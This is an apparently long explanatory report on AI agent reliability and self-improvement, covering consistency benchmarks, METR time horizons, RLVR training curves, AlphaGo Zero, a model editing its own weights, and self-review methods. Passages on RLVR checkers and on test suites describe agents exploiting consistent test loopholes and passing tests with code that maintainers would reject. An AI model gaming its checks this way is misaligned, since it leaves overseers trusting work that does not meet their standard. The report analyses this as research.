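Average success has risen a great deal since 2024, so it is natural to ask whether reliability kept pace. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tried to measure it separately. Their paper first appeared in February 2026, and the later conference version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They borrowed from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures are dangerous, and arrived at twelve measures in four groups:

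- Consistency covers whether repeated runs reach the same outcome, take similar actions in a similar order, and use similar amounts of time and money.
- Robustness covers whether performance holds up when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone rephrases the request.
- Predictability covers whether the agent's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails.
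- Safety covers how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm results.

The overall score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety on its own, because an average could hide a rare catastrophe.

Each model attempted every task five times on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 of its airline tasks because an earlier check had found errors in the other 24. Overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months of model releases, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. Newer models were noticeably better at estimating their own chances of success, but the outcomes of repeated runs still varied a lot. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can attempt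 a task in more ways.

These results do not contradict the jump on Thinkingbox, because the measures differ. For each task, Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of outcomes as (2p − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half the time. If a new model raises the success rate on every task from 30 to 70 per cent, the consistency score stays at 0.16, while pass^5 rises from 0.2 to 17 per cent. Dependable success can therefore increase greatly while the consistency score stays flat. The flat score does mean that higher capability has not automatically removed the variation between runs. The paper's newest models also predate GPT-6 Astra, and 26 tasks is a small sample.

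### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

When a model is unreliable on hard tasks, the tasks may simply be at the limit of its ability. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tests models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The test, published in November 2026, has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of four close variants of a question with different names, wording or layout. The strict score is the probability that a model answers all four variants correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

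The best five of 18 models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their strict scores averaged 86 per cent. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest strict score, at 92 per cent. Small differences on a single try grew with repeated attempts. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 was 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one attempt and 29 behind on sixteen.

Even so, the strict scores are higher than they would be if mistakes fell at random. GPT-6.2 Sol answered 97.3 per cent correctly on a single try. With random mistakes, it would have got all sixteen answers right on about 65 per cent of questions. It did so on 87 per cent, because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Averaged across the 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong every time, and half from questions it sometimes got right.

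The models did not seem to lack whole skills. Failing one variant only weakly predicted failing the others, and most families with a failure had just one troublesome variant. Reasoning for longer before answering also helped. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score rose from 63 to 80 per cent between its low and high settings, although almost none of that gain was in vision, the source of most wrong answers. A developer can therefore make a model somewhat more reliable by spending more per attempt, which counts against the hope that reliability and low cost will arrive together.

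The scores exaggerate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Four people answered one question from each family, and 91 per cent of their answers were correct. They answered each question only once, so there is no human score to compare with the models' strict scores.

### How errors compound over a long task

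The same arithmetic applies to the steps within a single attempt. Suppose a repair takes 20 steps, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes the repair 36 per cent of the time (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 82 per cent of the time, so a gain of four percentage points per step more than doubles the number of working repairs.

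Steady progress can therefore look sudden. In the table below, each row halves the error rate per step.

| Errors per step | Success on 20 steps | Success on 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 12% | below 0.01% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 1.25% | 78% | 28% |
| 0.625% | 88% | 53% |

The 100-step task shows almost no improvement for two rows and then a rapid rise, just as the gains on the 20-step task shrink. Both patterns can occur without the AI improving itself, so a sudden jump on a long task is poor evidence of a feedback loop.

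The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Real agents can notice a failed test and go back, which helps most when the mistake is visible and reversible. But in about 80 per cent of failed attempts on Thinkingbox, averaged across models, the agent had hit an obstacle such as a tool error or a failed lookup and not recovered from it.

### Time horizons at 50 and 80 per cent

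METR's time horizons give the longest record of how success falls as tasks get longer. METR runs an AI agent on all its tasks and fits an S-shaped curve relating the agent's success rate to the time people need for each task, on a logarithmic scale. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those rates. These lengths are in human time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

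The 80 per cent horizon is much shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when METR introduced the measure in March 2025, they were 15 minutes and 59 minutes. Both horizons grew at almost the same pace in the original data, doubling every 213 and 212 days respectively, and METR still describes the two trends as "very similar".

Because the trends are parallel, the gap between the 50 per cent and 80 per cent horizons does not close. If the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, it must double twice to reach the 50 per cent horizon's current length. With a doubling every seven months, if an agent succeeds half the time on one-hour tasks now, a new model will succeed on 80 per cent of them about 14 months later. At the four-month pace that Anthropic reported more recently, the wait for that new model is eight months, which is fast by most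 standards.

In an October 2026 critique, Nguyen and Fithian question how evenly the scale measures progress. METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Their curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than METR's did.

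They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Their correction mostly affects models whose 50 per cent horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes, but it also affects the gap between the 50 and 80 per cent horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes falls in the flat stretch, where a small change in the success rate shifts the horizon a lot, so the ratio of four to one is probably less reliable than it looks.

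METR's tasks have become too short for the models with the longest time horizons. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### From half the time to 99 times in 100

Much useful work needs more than 80 per cent. Ord proposed a simple way to extend the figures, borrowed from the study of how long people and machines last. The hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard rate stays constant through a task, its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, just as a radioactive sample halves over each half-life. The 50 per cent horizon, T, is then the agent's half-life, and its success rate on a task of length t is:

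success rate = 0.5^(t / T)

This is the same compounding of errors, measured over minutes of human work instead of steps. It implies that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon, the 90 per cent horizon about a seventh, and the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth.

Hamilton (2026) tested whether the hazard rate really is constant. He fitted a Weibull curve, which adds one number, κ, to the formula:

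success rate = 0.5^((t / T)^κ)

When κ is 1, this is Ord's model. When κ is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found κ below 1 for every AI model, typically around 0.6, and about 0.4 for people. A curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well, but Ord accepted the result because it was consistent across all the models.

The difference matters most far from the 50 per cent mark. For an agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours, the two formulas give:

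| Success rate | Task length, constant hazard | Task length, Weibull with κ = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 33 hours | 74 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3 hours 13 minutes | 1 hour 31 minutes |
| 90% | 1 hour 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 31 seconds |

If horizons keep doubling every four months and the shape of the curve stays the same, the table implies that success on tasks of a given length will rise from 50 to 99 per cent in about six doublings, or two years, with a constant hazard rate. With the Weibull curve, the same rise will take about ten doublings, or nearly three and a half years.

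A falling hazard rate might mean that agents make fewer mistakes once they are well into a task, but it could also arise because some tasks are much harder per minute than others. The hard tasks would then cause most of the early failures, and the long tasks that agents complete would mainly be easy ones. Ord had raised this possibility before Hamilton's analysis, and the large share of unanimous results that Nguyen and Fithian found makes it more plausible. In that case, the curve may not describe any single task. An agent might always succeed at some tasks that take a person ten hours and always fail at some that take a minute, so its owner would learn more from testing it on the tasks in question than from knowing their length.

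The data are not enough to show which curve is right at high success rates. METR's S-shaped curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord notes that it predicts a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times as long. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects that horizon to grow at a similar rate to the others, but nobody yet knows whether it is currently minutes or seconds long.

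## Training a model on its own successes

A developer whose agent fixes a fault on one attempt in ten can train it on the attempts that worked. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because a checker scores each attempt automatically. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, describe the usual loop:

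1. Take a batch of tasks.
2. Let the current model attempt each task several times.
3. Score each attempt, usually 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
4. Adjust the weights so that attempts that beat the average for their task become more likely and the rest less likely.

The adjusted model then makes the next batch of attempts. Heckel and colleagues trained a model with 3 billion weights on puzzles that required combining given numbers to reach a target. For each update, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 puzzles, or 8,192 attempts in total. It solved 2.5 per cent of the puzzles at the start and about 74 per cent after 150 to 200 updates.

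This is rapid mastery by most standards. The model supplied the attempts, and a training program that people had written used them to refine the model. The improvement didn't come from the model examining its own performance, and nobody had to work out why an attempt succeeded.

### Rare successes and unreliable checkers

The loop provides little training signal when successes are rare. If the repair agent succeeds on 10 per cent of attempts, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success 81 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups do. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular update rule, compares each attempt with the others in its group, so a group of 16 failures gives the model nothing to learn from. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that in a mathematical model of this training, a success rate of exactly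 zero never rises.

The puzzle-solving model could learn from a starting success rate of 2.5 per cent because that figure was an average. Some puzzles were easier than others, and the model uses the same weights for all of them, so learning to solve the easy ones can help with the hard ones. Heckel and colleagues also tried rules that gave more emphasis to puzzles the model rarely solved and updated the model even when every attempt failed. With these rules, the success rate reached about 80 per cent, compared with 74 per cent with GRPO. The rules made no difference for models that already succeeded 30 or 40 per cent of the time.

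The loop also needs a checker that can tell good attempts from bad ones. Rad and colleagues measure a checker's quality as the share of good attempts it passes minus the share of bad attempts it passes. They predict that training will raise the model's success rate if this difference is positive, leave it unchanged if the difference is zero, and lower it if the difference is negative. To test this, they corrupted the scores while training a small model to write Python programs, and its accuracy on new problems rose or fell as predicted.

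A checker can make many mistakes and still be useful for training. Suppose a test suite passes 95 per cent of good code repairs and 30 per cent of bad ones. If an agent succeeds one time in ten, 1,000 attempts include 100 good repairs, of which 95 pass, and 900 bad ones, of which 270 pass. Nearly three-quarters of the rewarded repairs are bad, but training still favours good repairs because each one is about three times as likely to be rewarded as a bad one.

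Rad and colleagues conclude that a noisy checker changes how long training takes but not its final result. That depends on their assumption that every bad attempt has the same chance of passing, whereas real test suites let some kinds of bad attempt through more often than others. If the suite always passes a repair that simply stops two users from opening the same file, that repair scores as well as a proper one, and training may make it the agent's most common repair. A consistent loophole is therefore a greater concern for developers than a higher rate of random mistakes.

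### How fast failures disappear

A simple model shows how the speed of improvement depends on the training rule. It is a large simplification, with one task, a perfect checker, so many attempts that luck plays no part, and a single adjustable number, θ, in place of billions of weights:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ))

When θ is 0, the success rate p is 50 per cent. It reaches 90 per cent at a θ of about 2.2, 99 per cent at 4.6 and 99.9 per cent at 6.9. The slope of this curve, the rate at which p rises with θ, is p(1 − p), so the curve is steepest where p is 50 per cent and almost flat where p is near 0 or 100 per cent.

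Plain gradient ascent, the most basic training rule, moves θ at a speed proportional to the slope. With η as the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps:

dθ/dt = ηp(1 − p)

The success rate changes at the speed of θ times the slope, so the slope enters twice:

dp/dt = ηp²(1 − p)²

Once p is close to 1, the failure rate q = 1 − p shrinks at about ηq², so q is roughly 1/(ηt). Each tenfold cut in failures therefore takes about ten times as long as the one before.

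A natural-gradient update measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's behaviour, not by how much it changes θ. In this model, that means dividing the slope by p(1 − p), so θ rises at a constant speed and the slope enters only once:

dp/dt = ηp(1 − p)

The failure rate now shrinks like e^(−ηt), and every tenfold cut takes the same time, about 2.3/η.

GRPO falls between the two. Rad and colleagues derive that its success rate p rises at a speed of η[p(1 − p)]^1.5, so the failure rate eventually falls as 1/t², and each tenfold cut takes about 3.2 times as long as the last. The table uses a learning rate for each rule that takes the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent in ten days.

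| Success rate | Plain gradient | GRPO | Natural gradient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% to 1% | 341 days | 41 days | 5.3 days |
| 1% to 10% | 36 days | 13 days | 5.5 days |
| 10% to 90% | 10 days | 10 days | 10 days |
| 90% to 99% | 36 days | 13 days | 5.5 days |
| 99% to 99.9% | 341 days | 41 days | 5.3 days |

Three developers could report the same ten-day rise from 10 to 90 per cent, then wait 11 days, 54 days or more than a year to reach 99.9 per cent. So even with the same task and checker, whether gains are rapid after the first successes depends partly on the training rule.

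The model also produces something that looks like a takeoff. Under plain gradient ascent, the success rate rises more than 600 times as fast at 50 per cent as at 1 per cent, because a more capable AI produces more successes to learn from. The rise then slows again. All of this happens without any improvement in the training method, so a burst of acceleration on one task is weak evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

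Real training differs from all three columns. At either end of the table, the attempts in nearly every group of 16 all have the same result, so the developer has to run many more attempts for the model to learn anything. The theory's predictions also depend heavily on its assumptions. Heckel and colleagues model GRPO as changing the probabilities of good and bad answers directly, rather than through a number like θ, and their equation implies that failures would disappear completely in a finite time. A developer can't use either calculation to predict how many days a real model will take.

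### Measured training curves

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) on how success rates rise with training. Their main tests used 1,000 maths problems that they had kept out of the training data, with 16 attempts at each. Leaving out the earliest part of each run, they found that an S-shaped curve fitted well:

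success rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used so far, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion weights, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the success rate over the next 50,000.

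Well past the midpoint, the gap between the success rate and the ceiling is proportional to 1/C^B. If B is 1, each tenfold cut in the gap takes ten times as much computing power, as with plain gradient ascent in the simple model. If B is 2, it takes about 3.2 times as much, as with GRPO. The measured curves therefore slow down near the ceiling in the same way as the first two columns of the table.

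The ceiling is a bigger obstacle to reliability than the slow tail. The best recipe had an estimated ceiling of 61 per cent. With that ceiling and a B of 1, a model that started at 20 per cent would reach 40.5 per cent at the midpoint, 57.3 per cent with ten times as much computing power and 60.6 per cent with a hundred times as much, but more of the same training would never take it past 61 per cent. The ceiling is an average across problems, so the model may always solve some and never solve others.

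Khatri and colleagues raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent by doing one part of the calculation at higher numerical precision, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling. Many other popular adjustments mostly affected how quickly a model approached its ceiling. People found these improvements, but an AI that found similar ones could keep progress going after a training run had levelled off, which the loop cannot do by itself.

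In theory, the training rule itself can cause a ceiling. Mroueh proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) that GRPO takes the success rate to a fixed point that is higher than the success rate of the reference model, the earlier model to which the rule compares the new one, but may be below 100 per cent. Khatri and colleagues left out the usual penalty for moving away from a reference model, so their ceilings probably have other causes.

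Newer results cast some doubt on the S-curve as a general law. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a simpler formula in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Over the first 200 updates, both formulas fitted the results almost equally well. When training continued to 350 updates, nearly doubling the computing power used, a model trained only on maths stayed closer to the simpler formula, while one trained on maths and programming levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Predictions for coding and planning tests were less reliable than those for maths.

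Even with a fixed gain per doubling, progress keeps slowing unless the developer spends more and more, as companies have done. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased the computing power for this kind of training more than tenfold between its o1 and o3 models. Some of the fast progress then therefore came from larger budgets, which cannot grow tenfold with every model for long.

### New abilities or more dependable old ones

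If training only makes a model's existing successes more frequent, progress will stop once the model has learned from all of them. *Self-Improvement in Language Models: The Sharpening Mechanism*, a December 2024 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues, sets out a theory of this kind. The paper starts from the observation that language models are often better at judging answers than at producing them. A model can therefore generate many answers, pick the best by its own judgement and train on those until it gives them at the first attempt, a process the paper calls "sharpening". A single round of training replaces a compute-heavy search at every use, but the simplest form of sharpening works only if the original model already produces good answers often enough to find them.

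*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training with an external checker goes any further. It compared models before and after training on maths, programming and visual problems, using pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

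For example, suppose the original model solves one problem on 30 per cent of attempts and another on 2 per cent. Training raises the first rate to 90 per cent and cuts the second to 0.1 per cent. The average success rate on a single attempt nearly triples, from 16 to 45 per cent. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the expected share of problems solved falls from 96 to 56 per cent.

A maths checker usually looks only at the final answer, so lucky guesses might have inflated the original models' scores. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models could solve on a school maths test. The original model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model did so for 23 of 25. They concluded that the training made correct reasoning more likely without adding new kinds of reasoning. Training a model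 on a stronger model's answers did add new kinds of reasoning.

Other studies reached different results. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues in which longer training let models solve more problems, and a 2026 study by Wen and colleagues which found that marking the reasoning as well as the answer can change the comparison. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. The trained model could solve a noticeable share of the problems that the original model had failed on all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve others. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even as the model learns to solve new ones. When the researchers restricted training to updates from the problems with the lowest success rates, the total rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

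In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the result depended on the task. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, maths training raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On a maths competition, the same training raised success on one attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. Adding programming problems to the training data reversed the direction of change on a programming test.

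The paper also examines how the models solved 240 questions. Training reduced the average number of different approaches per question from 3.24 to 2.66, yet 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used an approach that did not appear in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the original model never uses those approaches. The paper also proves that a model can solve more problems within a fixed number of attempts just by using rare approaches more often.

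Two papers from November 2026 offer some evidence that training mostly uses what a model has already learned. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* found that training changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented errors in arithmetic reasoning. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* found that models keep relying on features they learned before this training, so they improve mostly on easy problems. They can learn hard ones, but they forget some easy ones in the process.

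The evidence does not fully support either side. Ordinary training mainly makes existing successes more frequent, though some models also learn to solve problems they had not been seen to solve before. Models can also lose the ability to solve some problems, and how much they lose depends on the training data and method. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) found that one improved method did better mostly because it preserved the ability to solve problems that the original model could occasionally solve. Most of these experiments used small open models, so they reveal little about the much longer training runs at leading companies.

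For forecasting, the distinction between gaining a new ability and making an old one dependable matters less than the dispute suggests. An agent that gets each step of a 20-step repair right half the time will complete the repair about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99 per cent, it will complete the repair 82 per cent of the time. It needs no new skill to do this, yet nobody would have seen it complete the repair before the training. More dependable steps also lead to successes on longer tasks, which the next round of training can use, so repeated rounds can take the model well beyond what the original could show in a thousand attempts.

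### The example of AlphaGo Zero

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), by David Silver and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, describes AlphaGo Zero, a system that trained on its own play. It started with the rules of Go and random moves, and studied no human games. A neural network suggested moves and estimated who would win. A search program then ran about 1,600 simulations per move and usually found a better move than the network's first suggestion. The network learned to predict the search's choices and the winner of each game, which made the next search stronger.

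After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100 games to none, using 4 specialised chips while the older program used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version.

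Yudkowsky took AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he pointed out that the program played better without centuries of human knowledge of Go, and that a single laboratory had achieved this with a fairly simple design. He thought Hanson's view implied that such progress would need many specialised parts from contributors across the economy.

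Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists or making predictions by linear regression, but that together they had come nowhere near human-level AI. He accepted AlphaGo Zero as a valuable new tool of this kind, but doubted it was close to the last one needed.

Later progress partly supported each of them. One broad type of language model now handles writing, programming and mathematics, which is evidence against needing a separate tool for each. But those models learned from an enormous amount of human text, whereas AlphaGo Zero learned without human knowledge. AlphaGo Zero rapidly mastered one game, but it did not improve its own learning method or demonstrate transfer or self-sustaining acceleration.

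Go suits this kind of training unusually well. A computer can easily simulate millions of games, and the rules determine every result without error. Playing against itself also gives the program an opponent of about its own strength, so it wins around half its games, the success rate at which the simple model learns fastest. The repair agent has no such opponent, so someone has to supply faults of the right difficulty. Passing a test suite also doesn't prove that a repair is good. Mathematics with a proof checker is much closer to Go, although someone still has to choose which statements are worth proving.

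### A model that edits its own weights

In all of these cases, people wrote the rule that turned scores into changes to the weights. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, left that step to the model. They gave an open 27-billion-weight model access to its own weights, its graded answers to practice maths problems and a limited number of test runs, and they blocked all ordinary training. The model had to diagnose its errors, write code to change particular weights, and compare the edited version with the original on the same problems. The paper calls this "self-rewriting".

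In the main experiment, the researchers' software tested each finished edit on problems set aside for testing, and the model then decided whether to submit it. Five of eight sessions ended without a submitted edit. On 490 new problems with eight answers each, the three submitted edits raised accuracy from 57.2 per cent to 57.8, 61.3 and 63.8 per cent. The smallest gain could easily be due to chance, but the other two are well beyond what chance would explain. The best edit raised one setting by 0.5 in each of 48 layers of the network, and the session took a few hours on a single GPU.

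The gain came from finishing more answers. The original model ran out of space on 33.6 per cent of them, often because it kept writing after reaching the result. In one case it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The best edit cut that share to 26.1 per cent. Dividing the correct answers by the finished ones gives about 86 per cent both before and after the edit, so the model became more dependable, but its finished answers were no more accurate.

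Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and no edited model took part in the next round, so the process was less cumulative than Fan and colleagues make it sound when they write that accuracy "only rises" over the sessions. The three edits happened to come in order of increasing accuracy, which chance alone would produce one time in six. The authors leave further self-editing by an edited model to future work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey published two months earlier, argues that repeated optimisation alone is not recursive improvement, and concludes that existing studies had not established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

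The model did better at finding a fault that the researchers had planted. In a copy of the model, they replaced eight rows of one matrix with random noise, which left the copy unable to solve any of the test problems. The undamaged model found the right matrix and limited its extreme values, which raised the copy's accuracy to 33 per cent, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original. It also changed 19 other matrices, and without those changes the copy would have reached 55 per cent. The repair also raised accuracy from 7 to 70 per cent on image problems that the model had not used to find it. Most weaknesses of a language model probably do not have a single cause that is so easy to locate.

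Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model made no edit, the 4-billion-weight model broke itself in its own tests and withdrew its changes, and the 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale, though they analysed only one session per task for each smaller model. The 27-billion-weight model also withdrew its edit when its answers were the same length as the others'. It first succeeded after the researchers shortened the answers, which reduced the compute each test needed and let it run 15 comparisons instead of 5.

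## Agents that review their work and rewrite their own code

Few agents can edit a model's weights, but any agent can review an answer before submitting it. Many can also store notes about what went wrong, and some can rewrite the scaffold that runs them. These methods come closer than ordinary training to the idea of an AI that examines and refines its own performance.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

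A review can turn a wrong answer into a right one, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose each round of review repairs a wrong answer with probability r and spoils a right one with probability s. If the success rate is p before the round, then afterwards:

new success rate = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)r

With r = 0.3 and s = 0.05, an agent that starts at 50 per cent goes to 62.5, 71 and 76 per cent over three rounds. The rate levels off when repairs and spoiled answers balance:

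ceiling = r / (r + s)

Accuracy here has a ceiling of about 86 per cent. Each round closes 35 per cent of the remaining gap, so the first round adds 12.5 percentage points and the fifth about 2. Early rounds gain the most because there are more wrong answers to fix and fewer right ones to spoil.

An agent that starts above the ceiling gets worse. If an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time goes through the same review, then out of 100 answers the review repairs 1.5 and spoils 4.75 on average, so the success rate drops to about 92 per cent. A review that helps a mediocre agent can therefore harm a nearly reliable one. To sustain a success rate of 99 per cent while still repairing 30 per cent of wrong answers, the review could spoil only about three right answers in a thousand.

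The values of r and s depend largely on the checker. Suppose the checker rejects 60 per cent of wrong answers and 10 per cent of right ones, and the agent rewrites whatever is rejected. If half of the rewrites are right, r is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 and s is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, the values used above. In the table, only the checker changes.

| Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
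| 60% | 60% | 50% |
| 60% | 10% | 86% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% |
| 60% | 1% | 98% |
| 60% | 0% | 100% |

If the checker can't distinguish correct work from incorrect work, the agent's success rate stays at 50 per cent, the same as for a fresh rewrite. Reducing false alarms raises the agent's maximum success rate a lot, while catching more errors raises it only a little.

The 100 per cent in the last row is based on the assumption that the checker has a 60 per cent chance of catching each wrong answer in every round, regardless of earlier rounds, but real checkers miss some kinds of error every time. METR found in March 2026 that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests. A change can pass the tests and still be hard to maintain, or break something that the tests don't cover. An agent that revises its code until the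 tests pass could therefore score 100 per cent on the tests and only about 50 per cent by the maintainers' standard. More rounds with the same tests would not close that gap. A maintainer's comments might, but they would be new feedback from outside.

### When a model checks itself

Often there is no test suite, so the model has to judge its own answer. The best-known negative result comes from *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023). Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Ineliminable Anchor* that asking a model to reconsider can spoil correct answers, and that an experiment that uses the known solution to decide when to stop doesn't test whether the model can judge its own answer. In the repair-and-spoil model, stopping as soon as the answer is right sets s to zero, so the success rate can only rise, but this isn't possible when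 the agent is needed to find the answer.

The 2023 result is a poor guide to current models, because the effect of self-correction also depends on how developers trained the model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* cites later experiments in which a model's early mistakes made further mistakes more likely. But when Qwen3 reasoned at length before each step, its accuracy stayed fairly stable over 100 steps.

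A reviewer who has only the agent's own record can't detect some errors. The paper's example is a bibliography entry, which looks the same whether or not the cited work exists, so the reviewer has to search the literature. Similarly, the repair agent can't tell from its own code whether users who save a file at the same moment want the second save to overwrite the first.

Even correct feedback helps only if the agent acts on it. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models 97 data-analysis tasks from industrial quality control. In these tasks, an early check determines whether a later analysis makes sense. For example, analysing the variation in a gauge's measurements is pointless if the gauge is too imprecise. For 40 decision points, the study used matched data in which the same check sometimes passed and sometimes failed. The models made the right choice 92 per cent of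 the time when they should have continued, but only 19 per cent of the time when they should have stopped or changed course.

The models' failure to notice the problem explains only part of this. In 272 cases a model had correctly calculated and reported the result that should have made it stop or change course, and in 201 of them it took the wrong route anyway. The scoring was strict, since running the invalid analysis counted as an error even if the final report did not use it. Experts who read a sample of the reports estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47 per cent of these decisions, with an uncertainty range of 31 to 61 per cent.

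Peng and colleagues then told the models that stopping for a good reason would count as completing the task. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy rose from 23 to 79 per cent where it should have stopped or changed course, but fell from 82 to 67 per cent where it should have continued. Only 52 of the 300 decisions called for stopping or changing course, so its total of correct decisions fell slightly, from about 215 to 207. Its score on the benchmark's broader measure, which also covers methods and calculations, rose. Twelve of the 13 models still stopped or changed course less than half the time when they should have.

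In a follow-up on 32 tasks, stating the statistical rules plainly raised DeepSeek-V4-pro's accuracy on the stopping decisions by 25 percentage points, to 44 per cent, and barely reduced its accuracy on other decisions. The same statement lowered GPT-6 Astra's accuracy by 42 percentage points in cases where it should have continued. On a set of genetics tasks whose instructions spelled out the procedure, three OpenAI models made the right choice in 62 of 72 cases where they should have stopped. So the failure rate depends heavily on the instructions, and an instruction that improves one model's accuracy can reduce another's. The study is only indirect evidence about self-correction, because the researchers did not ask the models to critique and revise their answers.

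### Stored notes and the cost of testing them

Reviewing an answer improves only that answer. To do better on the next task, the agent has to keep something, such as a note, a "skill" (a reusable file of instructions or code) or a change to its scaffold. Finding out whether one of these helps can take far more work than producing it.

*The RSI Tax* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) compared agents that kept lessons in five different ways with an agent that kept nothing. The agents worked through 105 software updates and 89 command-line tasks, once with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and once with GPT-6 Luna. The researchers recorded each result before the agent could learn from it, and the models' weights never changed.

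The simplest method kept one note of at most 2,048 tokens. After every four tasks, the model read extracts from its failed attempts and rewrote the note, and nobody tested whether the new version was better. Three other methods, EvoSkill, Meta-Harness and RRSI, tested their changes by rerunning the agent on earlier tasks.

| Method | What it keeps | Average success | Total tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
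| No learning | Nothing | 54.5% | 0.93 billion |
| Simple note | One short note | 59.2% | 0.95 billion |
| ReasoningBank | A library of strategies | 53.6% | 1.00 billion |
| EvoSkill | Folders of skills | 55.4% | 3.04 billion |
| Meta-Harness | Changes to the scaffold | 57.1% | 2.55 billion |
| RRSI | Changes to the scaffold | 55.0% | 2.73 billion |

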